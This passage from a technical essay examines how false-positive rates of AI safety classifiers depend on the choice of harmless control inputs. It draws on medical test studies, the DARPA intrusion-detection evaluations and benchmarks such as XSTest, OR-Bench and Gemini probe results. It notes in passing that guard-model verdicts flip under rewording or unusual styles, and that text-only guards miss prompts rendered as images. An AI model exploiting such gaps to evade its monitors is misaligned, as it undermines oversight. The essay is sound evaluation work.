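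Biased samples can still be useful for comparisons. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) concludes that surveys which get the overall vaccination rate wrong may still reveal relative patterns. Similarly, a narrow control set can show that a new version of a gate flags fewer of the covered inputs than the old one, but the new version may still be worse on other inputs.

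### Three meanings of "arbitrary inputs"

A claim about the false-positive rate on "arbitrary" harmless inputs is ambiguous, because an average over all possible inputs is undefined until someone assigns each input a weight.

The false-positive rate can mean the average over a product's traffic, weighted by how often users send each kind of input. This is the rate that users experience. It can change even if the classifier does not. For example, if a product starts to accept whole books, very long prompts count for more in the average.

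A false-positive rate (FPR) can also mean the average over a reference collection, whose builder sets the weights. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested a linear probe on five harmless datasets and reported a combined FPR of 6.8%. Four of the datasets contributed about 10,000 prompts each, the cap Fomin had set for them, and the fifth contributed 1,001. Weighting all five equally would give a rate of 6.5%. The rates on individual datasets run from 0.4% to 17.4%, so other weights could produce any average between those two figures. Statistical models of benchmarks do not remove this dependence. Generalised accuracy, as NIST's *New Report* defines it, covers a broader universe of questions, but only those "similar to those in the benchmark".

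Finally, the false-positive rate can mean the worst case, which is the highest chance of a flag on any clean input. If a gate always treats the same input the same way, its worst case is 100% if even one clean input triggers it. Random sampling can estimate the two averages but not the worst case, because a sample of a million requests will almost certainly miss an input that occurs once in a trillion. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) reports that deliberate search has found harmless-looking inputs that gates almost always block.

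### Assumptions that would allow extrapolation

To draw conclusions about uncovered inputs from covered ones, a tester has to assume something about how the two are related. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that without an assumption about how a new population differs from the old one, nobody can determine a classifier's accuracy on the new population, even with complete knowledge of the old population and of the new inputs without their labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar result for classifiers that output a set of possible labels. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion.

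#### Similar strata

The simplest assumption is that the classifier flags uncovered inputs about as often as covered ones. Survey researchers make a similar assumption when they treat missing answers as "missing at random". Manski considers that assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attack detectors' false-positive rates on a curated control set hold for prompts from real users. The researchers set the thresholds of several detectors so that each would flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then ran the detectors on harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on the language model whose activations it read. Because each threshold was based on only 200 prompts, chance could explain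 rates up to about 9%, but not rates of 11.6% or more.

The small number of Dolly prompts does not explain why MTK flagged more harmless real-user prompts with the Dolly threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on an equally small set of real-user prompts, MTK flagged fewer. Thresholds also carried over better between two collections of real-user prompts than from Dolly to either collection, though still imperfectly. Similarity between strata is therefore a matter of degree that testers have to measure.

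A weaker assumption is that the false-positive rate on hard negatives is an upper bound on the rate for other harmless inputs. If a gate flags 6% of hard negatives, it seems safe to expect a lower rate on the rest. This is like assuming that untested people have a lower infection rate than tested people. If the assumption held, a hard-negative test would be enough to put an upper bound on the overall FPR.

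One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 6.04% of short hard negatives but 82.14% of very long prompts made from ordinary coding requests and large amounts of code. It flagged only 1.12% of ordinary coding requests at their normal length, so length made the difference. Its score depends on the highest-scoring tokens in the prompt, and adding tokens can raise a maximum but not lower it. A simple linear probe that averages over tokens flagged 11.41% of the short hard negatives but only 0.5% of the long prompts. A tester with only the short hard negatives would have picked the first probe, even though the linear probe is better for long documents.

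#### Smooth scores

Another assumption is that similar inputs get similar scores. If this holds and a covered input scores far below the threshold, untested inputs close to it should pass too.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models, which are classifiers that judge a language model's answers. They paraphrased answers without changing the meaning and checked whether the verdict changed. In one example, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" received a safety score of 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" received 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

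Such jumps were rare for answers that a model had first rated safe with high confidence. Depending on the model, 0.06% to 0.80% of these answers had at least one paraphrase that the model rated unsafe. For answers with middling scores, the share was 24% to 83%. Smoothness therefore holds fairly well for ordinary rewordings of inputs far from the threshold.

Verdicts were much less stable for unfamiliar styles. When Pinneri and Louizos rewrote answers as legalese, Shakespearean English, melodrama or pirate talk, one guard model's verdict flipped for 6.5% of the answers confidently rated safe, and another's for 18.9%. Training the models to give paraphrases consistent scores raised these figures to 10.0% and 26.9%, although it reduced flips on answers originally rated unsafe. These are not false-positive rates, because the experiment tested answers rather than requests and counted an answer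 as flipped if any one of its paraphrases changed the verdict. They still show that a change of style alone can cause a guard model to flag a harmless text.

Smooth scores also help predict a classifier's behaviour only on inputs close to those tested. A short question and a 900,000-token prompt are not close under any useful measure of distance.

#### Known density ratios

A tester can also reweight the control set so that it matches the traffic. Let r(x) be the density ratio, meaning how much more common the input x is among clean traffic than in the population that the control set samples. Let flag(x) be 1 if the gate flags x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

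FPR on traffic = expected value of r(x) × flag(x) over the control population

When inputs are divided into strata, the ratio r for each stratum is its share of clean traffic divided by its share of the control set. The formula is exact if the ratio is known and finite, but *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) warns that weighting by this ratio can be unstable in finite samples.

Suppose a control set of 1,000 inputs contains ten long prompts, but long prompts make up 10% of clean traffic. Weighting the estimate to match traffic counts each of the ten prompts ten times, so one flag among them adds one percentage point to the estimated FPR. If the gate flags none of them, the 95% upper bound on the FPR for long prompts is still 25.9%, so long prompts could contribute up to 2.6 percentage points to the overall rate.

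If the control population contains no long prompts, the ratio is infinite and reweighting can't help. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) attributes this failure to the problem itself rather than to particular methods. Reweighting also can't correct for a change in the labels, such as when two products have different policies.

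Overlap between the control inputs and the inputs a classifier receives in use is a demanding condition for text, because a prompt has a very large number of features. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, proved that strict overlap limits how far two populations can differ on average, and that the limit tightens as the number of features grows.

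Even when the populations overlap, testers rarely know the ratio. A common way to estimate it is to train a classifier to tell the two collections apart and convert its odds into a ratio. According to *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020), this works well for similar collections but is often severely inaccurate for very different ones. In a toy example, an exponential increase in sample size reduced the error only linearly. Collections of prompts can be very easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a classifier that correctly identified which of 18 harmless and malicious datasets a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

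Testers can avoid this difficulty by reweighting on a few coarse features, such as topic, length and language. They then have to assume that the gate flags control inputs and real inputs equally often within each combination of features, which is a milder form of the assumption of similar strata.

Operators may also know the weights only in part. Suppose an operator knows that 20% of clean requests concern biology and 10% are very long, but not how many are both. If the gate flags 5% of long biology requests and 0.1% of everything else, the overall FPR is 0.1% if no requests are both and 0.59% if all the long requests concern biology. *Bounding MrP* (2026) recommends reporting the whole range in such cases. The paper covers estimates of local public opinion when the census gives the size of each group but not of their combinations. Its ranges were narrow enough to be informative in both of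 its applications, Swiss referendums and US opinion on same-sex marriage.

### Whether broad training is enough

A developer could reply that these limits are far too pessimistic. Companies train language models on almost every kind of text, so a gate built on such a model has a good basis for recognising harmless requests unlike any in a control set. On this view, a gate that passes nearly all ordinary requests of one kind should do the same for another kind.

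Some evidence suggests that results on tested inputs can indicate how a classifier will do on other kinds of input. When Kramár and colleagues prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as a classifier, it flagged 0.2% of short ordinary requests and 0.2% of very long ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found, mostly in tests of image recognition, that models which do better on familiar data usually also do better on unfamiliar data.

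Such a correlation helps a developer choose between models, but it does not make the two error rates equal. To predict the rate on unfamiliar inputs, the developer also needs to know the line relating the two rates, which usually takes labelled examples of such inputs. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with features irrelevant to the task can reverse the correlation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was consistent only on ordinary requests, since it flagged 6.7% of short hard negatives and 13.1% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

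Fomin's experiment is a more direct test of the reply. Fomin trained a probe on all but one of the datasets, measured it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset in turn. The five harmless datasets gave very different results:

| Harmless dataset left out of training | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Dolly | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | 2.0% |
| SoftAge | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts | 7.6% |
| Enron (company emails) | 17.4% |

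When the training data included other Enron emails, the probe flagged only 0.8% of new ones. The reply holds well for Dolly but fails for Enron. Some of the other training datasets contain attacks hidden in emails and similar documents, so the probe may have learned to associate emails with attacks. These were simple classifiers trained on about 100,000 examples, and a production gate with much more training data could generalise better. But a developer who had tested only on Dolly would not have found the false positives on emails.

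The same design on a larger scale would give better evidence for the reply. The developer would draw kinds of harmless input at random, in proportion to their share of the traffic, and keep each kind out of both training and threshold-setting before testing on it. Each kind would need at least 299 independent inputs to establish a false-positive rate below 1%. If 59 such draws all showed rates below 1%, the developer could say with 95% confidence that less than 5% of harmless traffic belongs to kinds with a higher rate. If only five kinds were tested and all passed, the developer could say only that less than 45% does.

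Another check needs no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when neural networks' accuracy on familiar data has a linear relationship with their accuracy on unfamiliar data, the rates at which pairs of networks agree on the two kinds of data follow the same linear relationship. When the relationship between accuracies is weak, so is the one between agreement rates. A developer could therefore train several versions of a gate and measure how often they disagree on unlabelled traffic. Frequent disagreement would be a warning against extrapolating from the control set. Agreement is weaker evidence, because gates trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If all of them associate emails with attacks, they will all flag harmless emails.

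## Earlier evidence from medical tests and intrusion detection

Medical researchers and network engineers encountered the problem of unrepresentative controls decades before AI developers did. Medical researchers have measured how much the choice of controls changes a test's apparent accuracy. The evidence from network security comes mainly from one influential benchmark that used simulated harmless traffic.

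### Healthy volunteers and patients

The easiest way to evaluate a new medical test is to compare its results in people who certainly have the disease with its results in healthy volunteers. But doctors mostly use diagnostic tests on patients with symptoms, many of whom have another illness that can also produce a positive result. Suppose a blood test is falsely positive for 2% of healthy people and 20% of people with other illnesses of the same organ. A study with healthy controls would report a specificity (1 − FPR) of 98%, but the specificity would be 80% in a clinic where everyone without the disease has one of those other illnesses.

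Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem, which later authors named spectrum bias, in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978). They argued that a study needs a broad range of patients both with and without the disease, or the test may look better than it is at confirming the disease and ruling it out. Their examples included carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood protein that researchers had hoped would reveal bowel cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, which was meant to detect bacterial infections. Both tests caused early optimism and then disappointment, which Ransohoff and Feinstein thought better study design might have prevented.

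For a safety classifier, ordinary benign inputs are like healthy volunteers, and hard negatives are like patients who have similar symptoms but not the disease. But doctors order a diagnostic test mainly for people who might be ill, whereas a gate usually scores every request. Most of the harmless inputs a gate scores are therefore ordinary, and a control set made up only of hard negatives can overstate its false-positive rate. In both fields, the controls should come from the population on which the test will be used.

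### One gate or two

Medical researchers also use the word "gate", but they mean a set of criteria for admitting people to a study. In a one-gate study, everyone enters under the same criteria, such as having a swollen leg that might contain a blood clot. A reference test, the best available method of diagnosis, then determines who has the disease. A two-gate study has one set of criteria for people with the disease and another for people without it. *Use of test accuracy study design labels in NICE's diagnostic guidance* quotes these definitions from work by Rutjes and colleagues in 2005.

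Rutjes (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, warns that restricting who can be a case or a control can change a test's estimated accuracy. Studies with such restrictions can still be useful early on. For example, if a test is often positive even in healthy people, researchers can drop it before a larger study. But a two-gate study meant to measure how well a test performs in a clinic should closely mimic a study of ordinary patients.

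The bias comes from whom researchers recruit, rather than from sampling the two groups separately. From 1,295 consecutive patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, researchers drew samples with one to four unaffected patients for each affected one. Two tests had very similar accuracy in these samples and in the full group, because the controls came from the same patients. When researchers recruit controls elsewhere, they tend to choose people whose health is more clear-cut than that of clinic patients, according to UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*.

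Most tests of safety classifiers are two-gate studies, since developers collect attacks from one source and harmless prompts from another. Shadow deployment is closer to a one-gate study because all the requests come from users, and reviewers decide afterwards which ones were harmless.

### How much the choice of controls matters

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, compared study designs across 184 original studies of 218 diagnostic tests. They took the studies from published meta-analyses, so they could compare well-designed and badly designed studies of the same test. Their measure of accuracy was the diagnostic odds ratio:

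DOR = [TPR / (1 − TPR)] / [FPR / (1 − FPR)]

A higher diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) means the test separates sick people from healthy ones better. Lijmer and colleagues used a regression to estimate the relative diagnostic odds ratio (RDOR), which is the DOR in studies with a particular flaw divided by the DOR in studies without it. Studies that compared known patients with a separate control group had DORs about three times as high as those of studies in a clinical population (RDOR 3.0, 95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

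An RDOR of 3 does not mean that the false-positive rate is three times too low. Suppose a two-gate study reports a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, which gives a DOR of 81, and the DOR in the clinic is only 27. Several pairs of rates would fit:

| Source of the exaggeration | TPR in the clinic | FPR in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Sick participants only | 75% | 10% |
| Both groups equally | 84% | 16% |
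| Controls only | 90% | 25% |

Lijmer's result shows that two-gate studies tend to overstate accuracy, but not how much of the error is in the false-positive rate. If a study recruited only people with severe disease, the sick participants could account for all of the exaggeration.

A later review found a similar effect but measured it less precisely. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) examined 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses and found design deficiencies in all but one study. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had an RDOR of 4.9, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so this design may exaggerate accuracy greatly or not at all. The effect also varied between meta-analyses, so it probably depends on the disease and the test. The review found clearer evidence of a smaller effect, an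 RDOR of 1.5, in studies that did not enrol patients consecutively.

These averages can't serve as a correction factor for safety classifiers. With Abbasi and colleagues' detector, the odds of a false flag were 4.7 times as high on hard negatives as on ordinary benign sessions, which is in the range of the medical results. But with one of Kramár and colleagues' probes, the odds were about 400 times as high on very long coding prompts as on ordinary ones.

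Medical journals now expect authors to report how they found their participants. Under the STARD 2015 checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, authors must report the eligibility criteria, how they identified potential participants (such as by symptoms or earlier test results), and where and when they recruited them. They must also report whether participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series, and which other diagnoses people without the disease had. Readers can use this information to judge whether the controls resemble their own patients. STARD only sets standards for reporting, so it doesn't forbid healthy controls.

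### The DARPA evaluations

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network and raises an alarm when it detects an attack. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared such systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, 2000) describes the first evaluation. The researchers considered recording traffic on a real network, but that would have exposed private information, and removing it would have meant checking every email, file transfer and web session. Attacking a live network could also have damaged it.

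They therefore built a private network that imitated a small Air Force base. Software simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and other users, who sent mail, browsed copies of real websites and logged in to remote computers. Some emails were random text with the same frequencies of words and word pairs as about 10,000 real messages. The mix of services and the variation in traffic over the day resembled those at real bases.

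Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with labelled attacks and were then tested on two weeks of unlabelled traffic. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected 63% to 93% of the attacks of types they had already seen, depending on the category. The test had about 66,000 normal sessions a day, so ten false alarms is an FPR of about 0.015% per session.

This sample is much larger than most control sets. Ten false alarms a day over the ten days of test traffic would be 100 in 660,000 sessions. If sessions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate would run from only 0.012% to 0.018%. The remaining uncertainty was whether simulated sessions cause false alarms as often as real ones.

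In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh found no evidence that the simulated network traffic used to test detectors produces false alarms at the same rate as real traffic. The published descriptions compared the two on features such as word frequencies in email and the use of common programs, but nobody had shown that these features determine false alarms. Nobody had reported running the detectors on both kinds of traffic to compare the rates, either. Real networks also carry a lot of odd but legitimate data, such as malformed fragments and sudden floods of packets from badly written software. As far as McHugh could tell, the designers of the simulation had not considered including such data.

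McHugh also criticised the units used to report false alarms. DARPA wanted a false-alarm rate of 0.1% but did not specify whether this meant 0.1% of packets, sessions or something else. Lincoln Laboratory reported false alarms per day, which depends on how busy the network is. McHugh estimated that the simulated base carried only tens of kilobits per second. One university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500 kilobits per second. On a network carrying megabits per second, the same detectors might produce ten to a hundred times as many false alarms a day.

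McHugh argued that experimenters who use an artificial environment have to show that it did not affect the result, and concluded that the false-alarm results deserved little weight until someone validated the background traffic. This does not prove that the published rates were too low. The finding that the systems were poor at detecting new attacks was much less affected, because it hardly depended on the background traffic.

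### Artefacts in the simulated traffic

Three years later, Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, tested the background traffic with a detector that they thought "could not possibly work". It looked at one byte in each packet that opens an incoming connection. It recorded the values of that byte during training, then raised an alarm at any new value.

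On the 1999 data, the best version looked only at the third byte of the sender's address. It detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the official evaluation had detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed for, with up to 100 false alarms allowed.

Mahoney and Chan then mixed in an equal duration of real traffic from a university server, in both training and testing:

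| Byte checked | Attacks detected, simulated traffic | False alarms, simulated traffic | Attacks detected, mixed traffic | False alarms, mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Time-to-live field | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Window size, high byte | 15 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| Connection options, fourth byte | 15 | 2 | 0 | 255 |
| Destination port, high byte | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1,664 |

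The real traffic added only about 80% more packets of the kind the detector checked, so volume alone can't explain the increases in the last three rows. In the first row, false alarms fell. Presumably the real training traffic included every value of that byte, so the detector could no longer flag any value, harmless or dangerous.

The simulated traffic was too regular. Outside computers opened connections from 29 different addresses in the simulation and 24,924 in the real traffic. Web requests named 5 kinds of browser or other client software in the simulation and 807 in the real traffic. New values soon stopped appearing in the simulated data but kept coming in the real data, where 53% of the addresses appeared only in the second half of the collection. A detector that treats new values as suspicious will keep raising false alarms on traffic like the real data, no matter how long it is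 trained.

The real traffic came from one server behind a firewall, was recorded mostly in 2002, and contained a few attempted attacks, so some of the difference may reflect the site or the year rather than the simulation. A single-byte detector is also much cruder than the systems in the official evaluation, but a more sophisticated detector, LERAD, was affected too. With 100 false alarms allowed, it detected 87 attacks in the simulated traffic but only 30 in one of the mixed sets.

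Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, noted that the data was still widely used despite its known artefacts. They confirmed that it lacked damaged or unusual background packets and also found extreme variation over time.

The same thing could happen when a language model writes the prompts for a control set. If they have fewer typing errors, pasted fragments and abrupt changes of subject than real users' prompts, a gate may flag them less often. Testers can check by running the gate on both kinds of prompt, the comparison McHugh found missing from the 1998 intrusion-detection evaluation.

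### How low a false-alarm rate must be

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates how low the false-alarm rate has to be when attacks are rare. Its example is a small installation with a few dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. Axelsson assumes two intrusions a day and counts every ten records as one event, so 2 events in 100,000 are intrusions.

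If the detector catches every intrusion and has an FPR of 1 in 100,000, it raises about two true alarms and one false alarm a day, so about 66% of its alarms are correct. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% are correct. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, the detector raises 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are correct even if it catches every intrusion. Axelsson concludes that the FPR must be below 1 in 100,000 per event. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time.

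Showing that a false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent harmless events without a false alarm, by the zero-flag formula. The installation produces that many in three days, but a hand-made control set would never reach that size. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. The best system in the 1998 DARPA evaluation came close to the requirement, but only on the simulated traffic. Axelsson suspected that this traffic varied too little between training and testing, which would favour detectors with too narrow a model of normal activity.

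The limit of 1 in 100,000 applies only to this installation and to alarms a person has to investigate. A gate that reroutes a request automatically does not use an operator's attention, so its acceptable FPR depends on how badly a mistaken flag affects the user.

### Where the analogy fails

A hospital can define its target population before a study begins, for example as all adults who arrive with a suspected clot, and then enrol them all. Users of a general-purpose AI model can send it anything from a one-line question to a whole code repository. A developer can define the population as last month's requests, but can't list in advance the kinds of input it contains.

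Chat traffic also changes faster than a clinic's patient population. People with suspected clots are likely to have a similar mix of symptoms from one year to the next, so an FPR measured in a well-run medical study may stay useful for years, while a gate's FPR can be out of date after the next product launch.

Medical researchers can usually check a test against a separate reference test, but the correct label for a prompt depends on the developer's policy, and people can disagree about how to apply it. Intrusion detection has the same problem. McHugh pointed out that the 1998 evaluation had no published security policy, so whether a harmless-looking probe of the network counted as an attack was a matter of opinion.

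In other ways, AI developers have an easier task. A hospital must recruit and test each patient, but a developer can run a gate on a million recorded requests at little cost. Lincoln Laboratory simulated its traffic partly so it could share the data with other researchers. A developer that only wants to count flags can use real conversations without publishing them, although outsiders then cannot check the count.

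## One classifier tested on several kinds of harmless input

McHugh wanted someone to run the same intrusion detectors on simulated and real traffic and compare the false alarms. AI researchers have since made several similar comparisons with safety classifiers. They keep the classifier and its threshold fixed and change only the harmless inputs, so any difference in the false-positive rate comes from the inputs or from chance.

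### Two hard-negative benchmarks

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote the XSTest (2024) prompts by hand. The 250 safe prompts come in ten types of 25 each. One type uses words with a second, violent meaning. Others use figurative language, ask about violence in a video game, request the definition of an alarming word, or ask about a historical atrocity. The 200 unsafe prompts use similar wording to ask for something dangerous. A classifier that flags both a safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart is probably reacting to the words rather than the request.

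XSTest has 25 prompts of each type, so its overall false-positive rate gives each type the same weight, however often people ask such questions. Results for a single type are also imprecise. If a classifier flags none of the 25 prompts in a type, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate for that type is still 11.3%.

OR-Bench (2025), by Cui, Chiang and colleagues, is much larger because language models wrote it. One model produced toxic requests, and another rewrote them as harmless requests that still sound toxic. A panel of three models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. This produced about 80,000 prompts in ten categories, such as violence and privacy. The benchmark includes a hard subset of 1,319 prompts that several leading models had refused. It also has 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

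The prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset were chosen because models refused them. The subset is therefore certain to be difficult for those models, and probably for similar ones, so the false-positive rate on it doesn't describe OR-Bench as a whole. Labelling by vote also leaves some errors. If 2% of the "safe" prompts were actually dangerous, a perfect classifier would flag them and appear to have a false-positive rate of 2%.

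### Four kinds of clean input to Gemini

The most detailed comparison is the study of Gemini classifiers by Kramár and colleagues, which covers only misuse for cyberattacks. It has four clean test sets:

- **Short ordinary prompts.** These are 33,132 coding prompts, mostly samples of user traffic with personal information removed.
- **Very long ordinary prompts.** The researchers took coding requests from the short set, asked Gemini to name related software projects, and placed the code of those projects before or after the request. The 812 resulting prompts average more than 900,000 tokens.
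- **Short hard negatives.** These are the security questions selected by experts. All but one of the published rates for this set are multiples of 1/149, so it probably has 149 prompts.
- **Multi-turn hard negatives.** These are synthetic conversations about security that resemble a gradually escalating attack but never become malicious. By the same reasoning, there are probably 61.

The study compares probes with Gemini models prompted to classify each input. The prompted models need no threshold. For each probe, the researchers chose the threshold that minimised the weighted error on validation data, in which the only clean inputs were short prompts unrelated to coding. The thresholds therefore did not account for long prompts or hard negatives.

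| Classifier | Short ordinary | Very long ordinary | Short hard negatives | Multi-turn hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.25% | 0.74% | 14.09% | 19.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.75% | 0.25% | 25.50% | 14.75% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 1.72% | 5.37% | 6.56% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 16.78% | 75.41% |
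| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 6.04% | 9.84% |

(AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly improves a program. The MultiMax probe takes the highest-scoring token for each of 20 learned patterns, called heads, and adds up the scores.)

Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged short hard negatives about 56 times as often as short ordinary prompts. Assuming independent prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate is 0.20% to 0.31% on short ordinary prompts, roughly 9% to 21% on short hard negatives, and roughly 11% to 32% on multi-turn hard negatives. Chance can't explain the gap between ordinary prompts and hard negatives, but it could explain the difference between the two hard-negative sets.

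Different classifiers have difficulty with different inputs. Flash flagged few of the 812 very long prompts, but the MultiMax probe flagged 667. The MultiMax probe was more accurate than Flash on short hard negatives, perhaps because the researchers included such prompts in the probes' training data, whereas Flash only had written instructions.

Length can strongly affect a probe that uses the highest score in a prompt. If a prompt of 900,000 tokens is divided into 900 blocks of 1,000, and each block independently has a 0.19% chance of pushing the score over the threshold, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9981^900, or about 82%. This is only an illustration, because real blocks of code are not independent and the MultiMax probe adds up 20 maxima. The experiment can't fully separate length from content, because the added code could contain something that looks like an attack.

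Kramár and colleagues repeated the tests with a stricter threshold, set by giving missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. The MultiMax probe's false-positive rate fell to 0.14% on short ordinary prompts but only to 23.40% on very long ones. The probe was then about 170 times as likely to flag a very long prompt as a short one, up from about 70 times. It also missed 57% of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards), up from 8%.

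### From separate rates to one rate

None of these rates is the FPR for Gemini's users, which depends on how often they send each kind of prompt. Suppose that all clean prompts are short, and that some share of them resembles the hard negatives while the rest resembles the ordinary coding prompts. Weighting the published rates by these shares gives:

| Share of hard negatives | FPR of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Flash's false flags that fall on hard negatives | FPR of MultiMax probe |
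|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0% | 1.12% |
| 1% | 0.39% | 36% | 1.17% |
| 10% | 1.63% | 86% | 1.61% |
| 100% | 14.09% | 100% | 6.04% |

(Kramár and colleagues' main results round Flash's rate on short ordinary prompts to 0.3%. With that figure, the combined rates would be 0.44% and 1.68% instead of 0.39% and 1.63%.)

When the share of hard negatives among clean prompts rises from 1% to 10%, Flash's FPR becomes about four times as high, although the classifier has not changed. At a share of 1.7%, hard negatives account for half of its false flags. A small group of users, such as security students, can therefore experience most of the errors while the average rate still looks low.

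Which classifier has the lower FPR also depends on the mix. Flash has a lower FPR than the MultiMax probe when hard negatives are rare, the two are about equal when hard negatives make up 10% of the mix, and the probe's is lower above that. An operator needs to know roughly what users send before choosing between them on false positives.

Uncertainty about the small set matters more as its weight grows. If hard negatives get 10% of the weight, their interval of 9% to 21% means the combined rate could be between about 1.1% and 2.3%. Testing more ordinary prompts would barely narrow this range, because the 33,132 already tested add almost nothing to the uncertainty.

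### Benchmarks that rank classifiers differently

*PGuard* reports the share of user queries flagged by many classifiers on four public datasets. Besides XSTest and OR-Bench, these include Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions that a language model generated, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Five of the classifiers show how much the results differ:

| Classifier | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
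|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 14.89% | 5.93% | 0.14% | 1.45% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 12.88% | 7.71% | 0.43% | 13.02% |
| PGuard (one variant) | 10.06% | 2.18% | 0.24% | 7.43% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.65% | 0.30% | 0.24% | 10.32% |
| WildGuard | 1.07% | 8.64% | 0.62% | 5.47% |

GradSafe has the highest false-positive rate of the five classifiers on XSTest and the lowest on Alpaca. WildGuard has the lowest rate on XSTest but the highest on Alpaca and OR-Bench, so the ranking changes even between the two hard-negative benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench. A developer could make any of several classifiers look best by choosing the benchmark.

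*PGuard* treats WildChat as benign traffic, but real users sometimes make harmful requests, so some of the flags in the WildChat column may be correct. If nobody removed such requests, the column shows flag rates rather than false-positive rates, and GradSafe's low figure could partly reflect harmful requests that it missed. Qwen3Guard-Gen's high figure also depends on the test's use of strict mode, which counts "controversial" inputs as unsafe.

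The choice of subset matters even within OR-Bench. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, ran two text classifiers on 100 hard prompts from OR-Bench and 100 others that they describe as ordinary. They report the gap between the share of harmful prompts blocked and the share of benign prompts blocked, from which the false positives follow:

| Classifier | Harmful prompts blocked | Hard benign prompts blocked | Ordinary benign prompts blocked |
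|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

WildGuard's false-positive rate of 8.64% in *PGuard* is compatible with the 13 in 100 on the ordinary set and far below the 78 in 100 on the hard set. A false-positive rate "on OR-Bench" therefore means little unless the author names the subset. Even the ordinary set may be harder than everyday requests, because OR-Bench's usual process starts from toxic prompts.

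The gap between hard and ordinary inputs can also be small. In one published test, a version of Meta's Llama Guard flagged 1.37% of AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and 2.20% of OR-Bench. These rates match 11 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and 29 of the 1,319 in OR-Bench's hard subset. If those counts are right, chance alone could explain the difference. A small gap on one pair of datasets doesn't guarantee a small gap on another. YuFeng-XGuard flagged 0.30% of OR-Bench and 0.24% of Alpaca, but 7.65% of XSTest.

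### When no flags means no input

Zhang and colleagues also converted their prompts into images. The only text was a fixed line asking the model to answer the question in the image. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 blocked none of the 100 hard benign prompts or the 100 ordinary ones. By the formula for zero flags, 0 in 200 gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the false-positive rate, which looks like a large improvement on 78 in 100.

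Both classifiers also blocked none of the 100 harmful prompts in image form. They accept only text, and the test software removed the image before calling them, so they received the same harmless line every time. GuardReasoner-VL, which also reads images, still blocked 99 of the 100.

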